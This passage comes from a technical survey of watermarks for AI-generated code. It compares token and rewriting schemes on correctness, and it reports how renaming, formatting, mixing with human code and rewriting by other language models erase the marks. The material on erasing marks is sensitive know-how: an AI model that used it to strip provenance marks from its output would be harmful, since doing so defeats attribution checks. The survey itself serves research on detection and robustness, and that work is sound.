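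Most of the signal therefore came from the English text. Neither SWEET nor STONE treats comments differently from variable names, so comments may also have contributed to the AUROC figures above.

Lin and colleagues' own method, Code Acrostic, marks tokens only after certain "cue" tokens. To choose the cues, they measured how varied the next token was after each token in a separate body of text. This gives a fixed list of tokens after which a free choice is likely, so the detector doesn't have to run the model again. Code Acrostic detected 85.4% of the whole answers and 34.8% of the code alone, which is about twice SWEET's rate on code.

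In a single run on HumanEval, the model solved 87 of the 164 problems without a watermark, 84 with Code Acrostic and 90 with SWEET. Lin and colleagues suggest that a mild watermark can improve code by adding useful variety, but a difference of three problems could easily be chance. The harm from a strong watermark was much clearer. At the tested strength with the highest detection rate, 59%, pass@1 fell from 53% to 38%.

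### Grammatical programs that don't work

In *CodeIP*, Guan, Wan and colleagues (2024) set out to build a token watermark that carries up to 20 bits, enough for about a million different messages. The green list depends on the message as well as the previous token. To read the message, the detector tries every possible message and picks the one whose green lists best match the code.

A payload needs a strong signal, so CodeIP used a bonus of 5 or 6. To limit the damage to the code, Guan and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the type of token the grammar requires next, such as a keyword or a name. CodeIP adds a second bonus of 3 or 4 to all tokens of the predicted type, then always picks the token with the highest total.

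In the earlier example, if `in` has a probability of 99% and a rival has 1%, the raw score of `in` is higher by $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$. A watermark bonus of 5 for the rival alone reverses this. If the network correctly predicts a keyword and the rival is a name, `in` gets a grammar bonus of 3 and wins. But if the correct token is `numbers` and the rival is `total`, both are names and get the grammar bonus, so the wrong one still wins.

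The network can also cause errors. A language model may write `range` as two tokens, `ran` and `ge`. After `for i in ran`, a grammar tool can mistake `ran` for a complete name and favour a colon, which produces `for i in ran:`.

Guan and colleagues tested three open models with about 7 billion parameters on 100 functions in each of five languages. They recovered the correct message from 86% to 100% of the functions, depending on the model and language. They considered HumanEval and MBPP programs too short to mark and used real functions instead. These came without tests, so they measured CodeBLEU, which scores how closely a program resembles a reference version. For Java code from Code Llama, the score fell from 29.0 to 23.4 with the watermark and rose to 27.1 with the grammar bonus. For Python code from the same model, it fell from 22.6 to 12.0 and rose only to 12.3.

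Kim and colleagues later ran CodeIP on benchmarks that include tests. Detection was excellent, with an AUROC of at least 0.945 on every benchmark, but very few programs passed the tests. Pass@1 was 9.3% on MBPP+, 7.3% in Java, 1.8% on HumanEval+ and zero in C++.

### Training a model to mark its own code

Instead of writing rules for where a mark may go, some researchers have tried to learn them. Guo and Cheng (2025), in *Practical and Effective Code Watermarking for Large Language Models*, present ACW, which uses the abstract syntax tree, a diagram of how a program's statements and expressions fit together. During training, ACW learns which parts of the code have substitutes and where to place the mark. (An unrelated method called ACW, which Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Universal Watermarking for LLM-Generated Code Detection*, developed, rewrites finished code.)

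ACW also divides tokens between the green and red lists according to their meaning in context. This division could help considerably if it puts interchangeable tokens on opposite lists. In the earlier choice between two equally likely names, a bonus of 2 would then produce a green name 88% of the time instead of 69%. Guo and Cheng report that detection improved significantly, with a negligible effect on whether the code works.

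Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWaRL*, change the model itself. They started with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and had it write up to four programs for each prompt. Each program receives a reward,

$$R = 0.4\,R_{\text{mark}} + 0.6\,R_{\text{tests}},$$

minus a penalty if the model drifts too far from its original behaviour. $R_{\text{tests}}$ is the share of tests that the program passes, and $R_{\text{mark}}$ is the probability that a detector assigns to the program being the model's own. Training then makes the programs with above-average rewards more likely. From time to time, the researchers also retrain the detector on the model's latest output, so the model and the detector gradually settle on a recognisable way of writing code.

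The weights ensure that a program that passes every test always gets a higher reward than one that fails them all, whatever the detector's result. Javidnia and colleagues report that the watermarked model had higher pass rates than the unmarked model on all four benchmarks they tried. But that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the watermark, because the unmarked model had not received the extra training with tests, which would probably have raised its pass rate with or without a watermark. A fair baseline would be a model given the same training but rewarded only for passing tests.

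Researchers also have to estimate a learned detector's false-positive rate from samples, as they do for a stylistic detector but not for one that uses a key.

### SynthID-Text on 364 programming problems

All the methods so far except Kuditipudi's change the model's probabilities or the model itself. SynthID-Text can work without doing either. It is much closer to what companies use, since Google has it in Gemini and Anthropic based Claude's watermark on it. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version on code in September 2026, using its distortion-free setting.

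Comparing one watermarked run with one unwatermarked run can mislead, because a model normally writes different programs each time. Nemecek and colleagues therefore generated every answer in three ways: with the watermark, without it from the same random seed, and without it from a different seed. Comparing the two unwatermarked versions shows how much results vary when only the seed changes. The team tested two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 364 problems from HumanEval and MBPP. Ten samples per problem gave 3,640 programs for each model and method. Before the runs, they decided to treat correctness as equivalent if pass@1 changed by no more than five percentage points.

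With Gemma, 61.8% of the watermarked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of the unwatermarked ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.4 to +2.1 points, well within the limit. Changing only the seed lowered pass@1 by 0.6 points.

On Llama, the watermarked programs did worse than the unmarked ones, at 60.7% against 63.8%. This difference of 3.1 points amounts to about 110 of the 3,640 programs. Its interval excluded zero and extended slightly beyond five points, so the result failed the team's equivalence test. Changing the seed had no comparable effect.

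The loss on Llama is puzzling, since in theory this setting shouldn't lower expected pass@1. Chance is a possible but weak explanation, because the difference is about three standard errors from zero. The choice of keys seems more plausible, since the guarantee holds only on average over all keys. If the key in use favours a bad token after a common piece of Python, the same mistake can recur in many programs. A confidence interval based on runs with a single set of keys wouldn't include this variation. A software error is also possible. Repeating the experiment with a few dozen different keys would help distinguish these explanations.

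Detection on code barely worked, with an AUROC of 0.55 on Gemma and 0.57 on Llama. Between 25% and 31% of the watermarked programs were identical, character for character, to the unwatermarked programs from the same seed, so no detector could tell them apart. These programs explain only part of the failure, because if they contributed an AUROC of exactly 0.5, the others would still have reached only roughly 0.57 to 0.60.

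The same watermark worked better on prose than on code. Nemecek and colleagues had the models answer 500 open-ended questions and set the detection threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. The detector caught 39% of the watermarked answers at 200 tokens. At 400 tokens, it caught 59% of Gemma's and 56% of Llama's. Code had less entropy per token than prose and was much shorter, with fewer than 1% of Gemma's programs reaching 200 tokens.

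The watermark had no measurable effect on the quality of the prose. Perplexity changed by 0.3% on both models, while changing only the seed on Llama changed it by 1.5%. A language model given unlabeled pairs of marked and unmarked answers rated most pairs as ties.

The detector in these tests took a plain average over all tokens. The gains from entropy weighting in Kim and colleagues' experiments suggest that a better detector could find more of the signal in code, although it could not recover anything from programs that the watermark left unchanged.

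### Wrong facts in marked prose

A month later, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* that watermarks, including the type that companies use, make models state false facts. They gave three open models a short Wikipedia passage and asked for facts from it, such as a number, date or name. For each watermark, they compared 1,000 watermarked answers with unwatermarked answers to the same questions, then subtracted the number of answers the watermark corrected from the number it made wrong.

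The researchers adjusted each watermark's strength until its detector caught a chosen share of the marked answers at a 1% false-positive rate. The next table gives the net loss of accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Watermark | 50% detected | 90% detected | 98% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain green list | 2.1% | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| SWEET | 2.3% | 15.0% | 23.1% |
| Gumbel-max | 0.6% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| SynthID-style | 0.5% | 2.7% | 4.8% |

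The table agrees with Nemecek and colleagues' results on prose better than the paper's title suggests. Ye and colleagues limited answers to 300 tokens. Nemecek and colleagues, using SynthID-Text on the same Llama model, detected the watermark in 39% of answers at 200 tokens and 56% at 400, so the 50% column is the closest match. In that column, the net loss was five answers in a thousand. Detecting 90% of such short answers presumably required a much stronger watermark than the one Nemecek and colleagues tested.

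A watermark that preserved the distribution of whole answers would, on average, correct as many answers as it spoiled. The consistent losses therefore suggest that the adjustments or the particular keys changed the distribution. Ye and colleagues propose that an early change of wording, such as "session" instead of "meeting", can also cause later errors. It alters the text that the model continues from, and the model then gives less attention to the passage that contains the answer. In their tests with the green list, this effect became the main source of errors after about 70 tokens.

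None of these tests involved code, so the percentages don't directly measure how often a watermark breaks a program. SWEET did slightly worse than the plain green list here but much better on code. But programmers also often need a model to copy something exactly, such as a function name, a port number or a constant from another file. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, a blood-sugar range of 145–162 became 145–160 in the watermarked answer. Code with a constant changed in this way would still parse, and it would pass any test that didn't depend on that constant. The same method could easily be adapted to test copying values between source files, which would measure this risk directly.

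### Short problems, small models and a limited set of tests

Watermarks are hard to detect in benchmark solutions because the solutions are short. Human solutions in HumanEval, MBPP and DS-1000 average 57 tokens, according to Lee and colleagues. With the same share of free tokens as in the earlier calculation, a green-list detector that scores only those tokens would reach an average $z$ of about 1.4 on a program of that length. *PromptMark* (2026), which tests marking code through prompt instructions, reports that HumanEval solutions also contain few comments and few names that the programmer can choose.

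Longer code was easier to detect in some of the experiments. Lee and colleagues also had StarCoder write whole Python classes, and the AUROC rose to 0.939 for the plain green list and 0.980 for SWEET. The share of tasks solved within five attempts fell only slightly, from 14% without a watermark to 12% with the green list and 13% with SWEET. In CodeIP, too, the message was easier to recover from longer functions. But a watermark that changes the probabilities has more chances to cause a mistake in a longer program, and the damage is hard to measure when the model solves only 14% of the tasks without a watermark.

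The models in all these experiments were small, with between about 1 and 16 billion parameters. It is hard to predict how the results would change with the much larger models that programmers use today. A better model may give the right token a higher probability, which would protect the program but weaken the mark. It may also spread probability over more good ways to write the same function, which would strengthen the mark. Coding agents also run their own code and fix what fails, so they might repair some of the damage, whereas the benchmarks above score a single attempt.

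Pass@1 can stay the same even if the watermark changes what individual programs do. In Nemecek and colleagues' experiment, about 70% of the marked programs differed from their unmarked counterparts. Unmarked programs from different seeds can also behave differently, so the test should be whether a marked program and its unmarked counterpart behave differently more often than two unmarked programs do. Running each pair on thousands of generated inputs, as Dristi and Dwyer did with refactorings, would measure both rates.

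## Marks placed in names, equivalent constructs and formatting

A tool that adds a rewriting watermark can parse the whole program before changing anything, to find places where the programmer or model could just as well have written something else. The message, usually together with a key, determines which option appears at each place. A place with $k$ options can carry $\log_2 k$ bits. Two ways of writing a loop provide one bit, and eight suitable names for a variable provide three. Four statements that work in any order provide about 4.6 bits, because they have 24 possible orders.

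### Three bits in a ten-line function

This function adds up prices, finds the highest one and takes 10% off totals above 100:

```python
def summarise(prices):
    total = 0
    highest = 0
    for price in prices:
        total += price
        if price > highest:
            highest = price
    if total > 100:
        total = total * 0.9
    return total, highest
```

Let the first bit be the name of the running total, with `total` for 0 and `amount` for 1. The second bit is 0 if the loop goes through the prices directly and 1 if it goes through their positions. The third is 0 if the running total gets its starting value before `highest`, and 1 if it gets it afterwards. The function above carries the message 000, and this version carries 111:

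```python
def summarise(prices):
    highest = 0
    amount = 0
    for i in range(len(prices)):
        price = prices[i]
        amount += price
        if price > highest:
            highest = price
    if amount > 100:
        amount = amount * 0.9
    return amount, highest
```

Both versions return the same result for any list of numbers. But each of the three changes can alter behaviour in other circumstances.

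Suppose the function also contained the line `print(f"{total=}")`, which in Python prints the variable's name along with its value. After the renaming, the log would contain `amount=`, and a script that searches the log for `total=` would find nothing.

The loop already causes a problem in this function. A caller might write `summarise(item.price for item in basket)`, which passes a generator, an object that supplies the prices one at a time and has no length. The original function accepts it, but the marked version stops with an error at `len(prices)`. A test suite that only uses lists would miss this error.

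The order of the first two statements doesn't matter as long as both set a variable to zero. If they were `total = float(next(lines))` and `highest = float(next(lines))`, each would read the next line of a file, and swapping them would give each variable the other's value.

The detector has to find the same three places again, usually without the original code. It will also read a three-bit message from an unmarked function. If people used all the options equally often, one unmarked function in eight would match any given message by chance, so a practical system needs many more places.

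### Names

A variable that exists only inside one function is usually the safest thing to rename, as long as the tool changes every occurrence. Yang and colleagues adapted two prose watermarks to code and compared them with SrcMarker. One replaced words one by one and sometimes changed only one occurrence of a variable. Between 23% and 32% of the functions it marked failed their tests. The other regenerated the whole text, and fewer than 1% of its functions parsed.

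The new name must not clash with an existing one. If `total` becomes `sum` and the function later calls Python's built-in `sum(prices)`, the call fails because `sum` is now a number. Renaming can also break code that refers to local variables inside strings. The data library pandas, for example, accepts a filter such as `"price > @limit"`, which stops working if the tool renames `limit` only in the surrounding code.

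Renaming a parameter can break calls that pass the argument by name. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* changes the parameter of `check_prime` from `num_val` to `NumVal` in its introductory example and describes the output as identical for all inputs. That holds for the call `check_prime(7)`, but `check_prime(num_val=7)` now causes an error.

Renaming functions, classes and object fields is riskier still. A field called `created_at` often becomes a key in a JSON file or a column in a database, so renaming it can make old data unreadable. Programs can also look up a name while they run, a technique called reflection. If the program assembles that name from pieces, a renaming tool may be unable to find it.

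*PromptMark* lists function names, class names, arguments and attributes as "safe" categories for a watermark. This is reasonable for a new, self-contained program, where no other code depends on the names yet. In an existing project, these names may belong to a public interface, which *PromptMark* warns against changing.

The scheme with the 24-bit payload encodes two bits in the style of each variable name: snake_case stands for 00, camelCase for 01, PascalCase for 10 and ALL_CAPS for 11. A single word looks the same in snake_case and camelCase, so the tool first lengthens short names, for example from `n` to `n_count`. With a typical message, about three quarters of the variables have a style that Python programmers don't normally use for variables. Many style checkers would flag such names.

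SrcMarker draws names from a large vocabulary. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, it changed `pos` to `circular`, a valid name but a much less informative one for a position.

### Equivalent constructs

The 24-bit scheme also uses eight pairs of Python constructs, with each pair carrying one bit. In most pairs, the two constructs differ in some situations, although *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* describes all eight pairs as equivalent. The next table gives an example for six of the pairs.

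| Pair | A case in which the two differ |
|---|---|
| `x = x + 1` and `x += 1` | `x` is a NumPy array that another variable also refers to. Only the second form changes it for both. |
| `a < b` and `b > a` | Both sides read the next value from the input, so the order of reading matters. |
| `a + b` and `b + a` | The values are text. "ab" becomes "ba". |
| `[]` and `list()` | The program has used `list` as a variable name. |
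| `x == None` and `x is None` | `x` is a NumPy array, and `==` compares every element separately. |
| A loop with `append` and a list comprehension | Later code uses the loop variable, which a comprehension doesn't leave behind. |

Python programs often don't declare variable types, so a tool given only `a + b` may not be able to tell whether it adds numbers or joins text. This pair is also the most common, providing 37% of the places for structural marks in files of about 94 lines.

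Languages with declared types avoid some of these problems. SrcMarker works on C, C++, Java and JavaScript. It marks code by choosing between equivalents such as `i++` and `i += 1`, `for` and `while`, or `if` and `switch`, and by changing where a function declares its variables. Its ten kinds of change allow 4,096 combinations in theory, but the functions in Yang and colleagues' collections allowed only 18 to 100 on average, or about 4 to 7 bits, because SrcMarker can only change features that a function contains, such as loops.

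Even changing a `for` loop to a `while` loop can break a program. In a C loop that begins `for (i = 0; i < n; i++)`, `continue` skips the rest of the body, but `i++` still runs. If a watermarking tool moves `i++` to the end of the `while` loop's body, `continue` skips it too, and the loop may never end.

Rewriting arithmetic can also change a program's results. *Large Language Models Are Effective Code Watermarkers* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CodeMark-LLM, which has a language model choose and apply the changes. One of its rules turns `a / b` into `a * (1 / b)`. With whole numbers in C or Java, `6 / 3` is 2, but `6 * (1 / 3)` is 0 because `1 / 3` rounds down to 0. With ordinary floating-point numbers, `49 * (1 / 49)` gives 0.9999999999999999 instead of 1.

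Another rule regroups `x + y + z` as `x + (y + z)`. For 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, this changes the result from 0.6000000000000001 to 0.6. In C, if `x` is −1, `y` is the largest possible integer and `z` is 1, the original sum stays within range, but `y + z` overflows, and the C standard doesn't define the result. Java's integers wrap around, so the two sums agree there.

CodeMark-LLM also has a rule that swaps the conditions in `a && b`. Programmers often rely on their order, as in `p != NULL && p->size > 0`, which checks that a pointer is valid before using it. The swapped version may crash. Some of the other rules, such as changing `i++` to `i += 2`, would change what a program does if applied literally. Presumably the model makes matching edits elsewhere, such as repeating the body of the loop. The model also checks each change and tries another rule if it finds a difference.

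### Layout and comments

Blank lines, spaces around operators and the wording of comments seldom affect what a program does. If every line could end with or without a space, a ten-line function would carry ten bits.

The best-known exception is Python's indentation, which determines where a loop ends. If `return total` is indented four more spaces, into the loop, the function returns after the first item. In JavaScript, a line break directly after `return` makes the function return nothing. Some comments also have an effect. A `//go:build` comment determines which systems a Go file is compiled for, and `# type: ignore` turns off a warning from Python's type checkers. A Python docstring looks like a comment but is part of the running program, and a command-line tool may print it as help text.

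The main weakness of layout marks is that formatters erase them. These tools, such as Black for Python and gofmt for Go, rewrite spacing and line breaks to a standard style, and many projects run them automatically before accepting a change. CodeMark-LLM includes spacing and blank lines among its rules anyway. The 24-bit scheme avoids the problem by reading its marks from the syntax tree, which doesn't record layout.

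Formatters usually don't change the wording of comments. Comments can be worded about as freely as ordinary prose, and in Lin and colleagues' experiments most of the detectable signal came from comments and explanations. But comments are easy to delete without affecting the program.

### Invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains several characters with no width and several kinds of space that look almost the same. Somebody could hide a message of practically any length in a file by inserting one zero-width character for each 0 and a different one for each 1. However, a search for unusual characters finds them all, many code editors highlight them, and one search-and-replace command deletes them.

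Invisible characters can also break code. Python rejects a file with a zero-width space between two words of code. Inside a string, the character causes no error, which can be worse. If the program compares a user's role with `"admin"` and an invisible character follows the final letter, the comparison fails for every administrator. JavaScript allows a zero-width joiner inside a name, so two variables that look identical can be different.

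In April 2025 Rumi, an education software company, reported that ChatGPT's new o3 and o4-mini models were putting narrow no-break spaces into longer answers. These look like ordinary spaces, and Rumi suspected a watermark. OpenAI told the company that the characters were a quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good answers, and that they weren't a watermark.

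The narrow no-break spaces would have made a poor watermark in any case. They involved no secret key, so anybody could add or remove them, and French typography uses them before some punctuation marks. Python also doesn't accept them between words of code, so a programmer who pasted in an affected line would get a syntax error.

### From four bits to twenty-four

Several systems choose names and constructs automatically. *Towards Tracing Code Provenance with Code Watermarking* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents CodeMark, which hides bits only in variable names. It represents the variables as nodes in a graph, and a neural network uses the neighbouring nodes to suggest names that fit the context. A second model, trained on source code, helps the network learn natural names.

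SrcMarker, from an overlapping group of researchers, added changes to constructs. One neural network takes the function and the message and selects a variable name and a combination of changes. Another recovers the message from the marked code. Training such a pair normally requires knowing how a tiny adjustment to the first network affects the result, but a program can't change by a tiny amount. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a third component to predict how each rewrite would alter the network's numerical representation of the code.

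*Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2025) presents RoSeMary, which uses a similar design but starts from CodeT5, a model already trained on millions of pieces of code. RoSeMary reached an AUROC of 0.97. A match on a short message is weak evidence of a watermark. With 4 bits, an unmarked program gets 2 right on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so under RoSeMary's formula for match strength even a perfect match scores only $z = (4-2)/1 = 2$. About one unmarked program in 16 would match all 4 bits by chance.

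An owner who reveals a watermark to prove ownership in a dispute shows others what to remove or copy, and code has few places to put a replacement. In RoSeMary, Zhang and colleagues address this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets an outsider confirm that the extracted message matches the owner's without learning what it is. Checking the proof takes less than 120 milliseconds.

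CodeMark-LLM needs no training because it prompts GPT-4o. It applies a change for each 1 in the message and leaves the code alone for each 0, so the message 0000 is the same as no watermark. To read a message, it searches a database for the original code and compares the two versions. A provider would therefore have to keep a copy of all the code it wanted to trace. A plain similarity search of that database could already show where most code came from, so the watermark would mainly help to distinguish copies given to different people.

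*MATRIX* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats every possible change to the code as a switch. A variable name has three switches: a capital first letter, an underscore at the end and an added suffix. In one example, `factorial` became `Factorial_val`. The message sets conditions on groups of switches, for example that an odd number must be on. Many settings usually satisfy the conditions and the tool picks one at random, so the same message doesn't always leave the same pattern. Each organisation can have its own set of conditions, which works as its key.

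The 24-bit scheme encodes a four-character label, such as "gpt4", with 6 bits per character. It adds at least 8 bits for error correction, so a file needs room for 32 bits or more. Files with just enough room averaged about 42 lines. In longer files, several places carry the same bit and the detector takes a majority vote.

The next table compares the four systems with the most detailed results. The third column gives the share of messages that the detector recovered in full from unedited marked code.

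| System | Languages | Message | Recovered | Effect on the programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SrcMarker | C, C++, Java, JavaScript | 4 bits per function | 75–95% | 97.6–98.0% passed their tests |
| CodeMark-LLM | The same four and Python | 4 bits per function | 93–96% | 99.3–99.9% passed their tests |
| MATRIX | Python | 2 or 4 bits, plus error correction | 100% where the message fitted | Pass rate fell by 0–0.14 points |
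| 24-bit scheme | Python | 24 bits per file | 100% | All files parsed |

SrcMarker read 91% to 98% of individual bits correctly, but a message is correct only if all four of its bits are. At 95% per bit, about 81% of messages would be correct if the errors are independent. When Yang and colleagues applied SrcMarker's structural rules one at a time, more than 99.8% of the resulting programs passed their tests. The pass rate was lower for the full watermark, which suggests that new variable names, or several changes together, cause most of the faults.

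MATRIX's perfect recovery applies only to programs with enough places to embed the message. Only 70 of the 164 HumanEval programs could carry the 4-bit sequence that encodes a 2-bit message. In APPS, a collection of programming problems, 361 of 760 programs could carry the 7-bit sequence that encodes a 4-bit message. In the shortest programs, MATRIX inserts a fixed mark that identifies only the organisation.

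Nie and colleagues also compared MATRIX with SWEET, the watermark that marks only tokens the model is uncertain about. On programs from StarCoder, MATRIX left the pass rates on HumanEval and MBPP unchanged, while SWEET lowered them by 2.4 and 7.6 points.

Sander and colleagues proved that a distortion-free watermark can't provide more evidence than the entropy it uses. This limit doesn't apply to a 24-bit message placed in about 40 lines by rewriting, because rewriting distorts the code heavily. A model would hardly ever write `1 >= NumVal` by itself. Such unlikely choices make the match convincing, but they also make the code look odd.

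### Marking by prompt and by rephrasing

*PromptMark* uses a prompt to ask the model to begin its names and comments with certain letters. A secret key selects these from the letters that most often begin names in human code. The method needs no rewriting tool or access to the model's probabilities. In human code, between 52% and 62% of names already begin with one of the selected letters. If the rate is 57%, five names would all match by chance in 6% of programs, and ten names in 0.4%. The only information the mark carries is which key matches.

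After each attempt, the software runs the tests and measures the strength of the mark. If either result is poor, the model gets feedback and tries again. It needed about two rounds on average. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% to 96.8% of the final programs passed their tests. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught 64% to 97% of the marked programs.

The pass rates can't be used to work out how many working programs the watermark broke. The two models solved only about 64% of the MBPP problems without a watermark, far fewer than with one, but they had only one attempt at each unmarked program. For watermarked programs, they could make several attempts and use the test results. The watermark prompt also included an instruction to use the function name that the tests expected. This may have mattered even more, because a single attempt with an early version of that prompt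 also did far better on MBPP. A fair comparison would allow the same number of attempts for unmarked programs and use the same instructions apart from the watermark.

The approach worked much less well on existing code. When the models were asked to refactor a finished solution using the chosen letters, they mostly kept the old names. The detector then caught only 1% to 21% of the results at the same false-positive rate.

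A model can also add a token watermark to finished code by rewriting it. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) tried this on reference solutions to 1,138 problems from HumanEval and MBPP. The model sometimes renamed the functions that the tests call, so they restored those names automatically.

The mark is often in the variable names. In one program that checks for non-prime numbers, the model changed `number` to `n`, `verdict` to `result` and `divisor` to `i`. The structure stayed the same, but the renaming cut the chance that an unmarked program would match the key as well as this one from one in 8 to about one in 300. `number` was a parameter, so code that passes it by its old name would get an error.

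The next table shows the results for Gumbel-max sampling with Llama models of different sizes. The detection rates are for programs that still passed their tests, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Parameters | Passed, temperature 1.0 | Detected | Passed, temperature 1.4 | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 59% | 1% | 16% | 29% |
| 3 billion | 81% | 1% | 53% | 13% |
| 8 billion | 92% | 3% | 71% | 29% |
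| 70 billion | 92% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

Even the most careful settings broke about 8% of the programs, assuming the original reference solutions passed their tests. The largest model preserved the code best but left no usable mark, because its choices had too little entropy. This suggests that the same might happen with today's much larger models. But a model that rewrites existing code can copy most of it, so it may have less freedom than one that writes a program from scratch.

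### What a tool can prove

Some changes can be guaranteed to leave a program's behaviour the same. Python's syntax tree leaves out spaces and ordinary comments, so a tool can check a layout change by comparing the trees before and after it, as Black does by default. Swapping two neighbouring statements that set different local variables to fixed numbers is also safe, because neither statement uses the variable the other sets.

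A tool could check a renamed local variable by compiling both versions and comparing the instructions. Python's standard compiler refers to a function's local variables by number, so an ordinary renaming doesn't change the instructions. Renaming `total` in the earlier line `print(f"{total=}")` would show up as a difference, because the compiler stores the text `total=` with the function. The tool would also have to leave parameters alone and skip any function whose variable names other code might look up at runtime.

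No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave the same way. Proofs are possible for many pairs, but Yang and colleagues considered strict checking infeasible for isolated pieces of code and used tests instead.

Other checks are weaker than they sound. RoSeMary's training includes a "functionality loss", but this compares the network's numerical representations of the two programs without running either. Xu and colleagues define equivalence as the same behaviour on all inputs and have a language model verify it. This doesn't prove equivalence, and the models in Dristi and Dwyer's experiment often changed a program's behaviour by mistake. For the 24-bit scheme, the only reported check on the marked programs was whether they parsed.

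Good test results also don't rule out faults. MATRIX didn't change the pass rate for GPT-4's HumanEval programs, 135 of which had passed before marking. Even if all 135 still passed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2%. In a project with 1,000 functions, CodeMark-LLM would break between one and seven at its measured rates, and SrcMarker between 20 and 24. The real numbers could be higher, because functions in a project depend on each other more than benchmark solutions do.

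A provider could restrict the watermark to changes that a tool can prove safe, but the message would be much shorter. The 42-line files in the test of the 24-bit scheme had about 12 variables each. If all the variables in a file were local and each had two equally natural names, they would carry 12 bits, which is half the scheme's payload, without any error correction.

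## Detector errors: marks lost to editing and false alarms on human code

A watermark detector can miss marked code or flag code that was never marked. Most of the detection rates so far come from programs that nobody had edited since the model wrote them, but real code rarely stays unedited. Formatters change its layout, and people rename variables or paste parts of it into larger files.

### How an edit weakens a token watermark

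The detector recomputes the key's numbers from each token and the tokens before it. As Dao and colleagues explain, the plain green list uses one preceding token, while SynthID-Text and textGrain use four. An edit therefore disturbs the changed token and the positions just after it.

The earlier function `count_even` has 31 tokens, counting each name, symbol and line break as one token and ignoring indentation. The name `total` appears three times. If a colleague renames it, then under the plain green list the code at 5 of the 31 positions matches the key only by chance. If the green list depends on the four preceding tokens, this rises to 11 positions.

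A new name can also split into a different number of tokens, and a formatter can change how spaces and line breaks combine into tokens. Both edits change the token sequence the detector reads without changing what the program does.

### Renaming, refactoring and formatting

In *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (2024), Suresh, Ugare and colleagues reported the first systematic test of watermark robustness on code. They had Llama-7B write HumanEval functions with two watermarks, the plain green list and a variant called Unigram that uses the same green list at every position. The detectors caught fewer than 30% of single functions, which had only about 100 tokens each, so the researchers scored three functions at a time. This raised detection to 79% for the green list and 76% for Unigram.

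After five random renamings, the rates were 57% and 20%. After five random edits, such as renamings and added print statements, they were 34% and 14%. Renaming affected the green list less with CodeLlama-7B, lowering its rate from 82% to 70%.

Unigram's large loss is surprising, because earlier work on prose had found a fixed list about twice as robust to editing. With a fixed list, changing a token doesn't change the colour of its neighbours. But names repeat in code, and a fixed list gives a name the same colour every time. A few green names may account for much of the score, and renaming one of them removes all its occurrences. Suresh and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

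Rewriting watermarks survive editing better, provided they don't depend on layout. Nie and colleagues edited programs marked with MATRIX, which uses both names and constructs and counts a match in either. Their detector found the mark in 96% to 99% of programs after renaming, 92% to 98% after restructuring by a rule-based refactoring tool, and 97% to 100% after formatting with Black. The ACW method of Li, Fu and colleagues did poorly after formatting because some of its marks are formatting choices. After renaming, its detector found the mark in 72% of programs.

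SWEET's detector caught about 37% of the unedited programs in this experiment and only 21% after renaming, so renaming caused less than half of the misses. Formatting also lowered SWEET's detection rate, which Nie and colleagues attribute to shifted token boundaries.

The effect of deleting comments depends on where the mark is. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, SWEET lost most of its signal without the English text. *PromptMark*, which places its mark mainly in the first letters of names, reports that deleting comments lowered its AUROC only from 0.98 to 0.95.

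A watermark that carries a message is harder to preserve than a yes-or-no mark. *SynMark* (2026) compares five token watermarks that carry messages, on code from the open model OpenCoder. The detectors recovered between 58% and 78% of the bits after renaming, and between 52% and 64% after changes to code constructs. Guessing would get half of the bits right. Even at 78% per bit, an eight-bit message without error correction would survive intact only about one time in seven.

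### Rewriting by another language model

Programmers now often ask a model to tidy up or refactor code that another model wrote. Such a rewrite can change names, expressions and structure together. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RoCoMark*, give the most recent measurements of how much of a mark remains. (This is not the Zhang who led the work on RoSeMary.)

RoCoMark is a rewriting watermark that hides a short message (four bits in the main experiments) in a program's names and constructs. During training, a language model repeatedly rewrites the marked programs, and the detector learns to detect features that survive. Its AUROC was about 0.97 on unedited code and about 0.90 with half of the variables renamed. The average fell to 0.74 after rewriting by five language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, counting only rewrites that still passed their tests.

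When one of these models, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, rewrote the marked programs, the detector caught 46% of them at a false-positive rate of 4.6%. RoSeMary caught 41% of its own marked programs, and SrcMarker caught 36%. The special training raised RoCoMark's AUROC on these rewrites only slightly, from 0.71 to 0.74.

Other rewriting tests gave similar results. MATRIX's detector found the mark in 51% to 54% of programs after GPT-4o rewrote them. PromptMark's AUROC fell to 0.71 when GPT-5.3-Codex paraphrased the code and renamed variables where necessary.

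Javidnia and colleagues report smaller losses for SWaRL, the model trained to write recognisable code. When Qwen2.5-3B refactored SWaRL's programs, the AUROC fell by 3.5% on HumanEval and 9.4% on MBPP. Qwen2.5-3B is very small, and a stronger model might change more of the code.

### A few marked lines in a human file

Human code around the marked lines weakens detection even if nobody edits those lines. Under the earlier assumptions, a green-list detector that scores only the free tokens reaches an average $z$ of 4 on 500 tokens of marked code. If a programmer adds 500 tokens of their own, the excess of green tokens stays the same on average but random variation grows, and $z$ falls to about 2.8. If the programmer instead replaces half of the original 500 tokens, $z$ falls to 2, which about 2% of unmarked files would reach.

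The number of tokens a detector needs grows with the inverse square of the share that still carry the watermark. If only one token in ten is still marked, the detector needs 100 times as many tokens as it would for a fully marked file, or 50,000 instead of 500.

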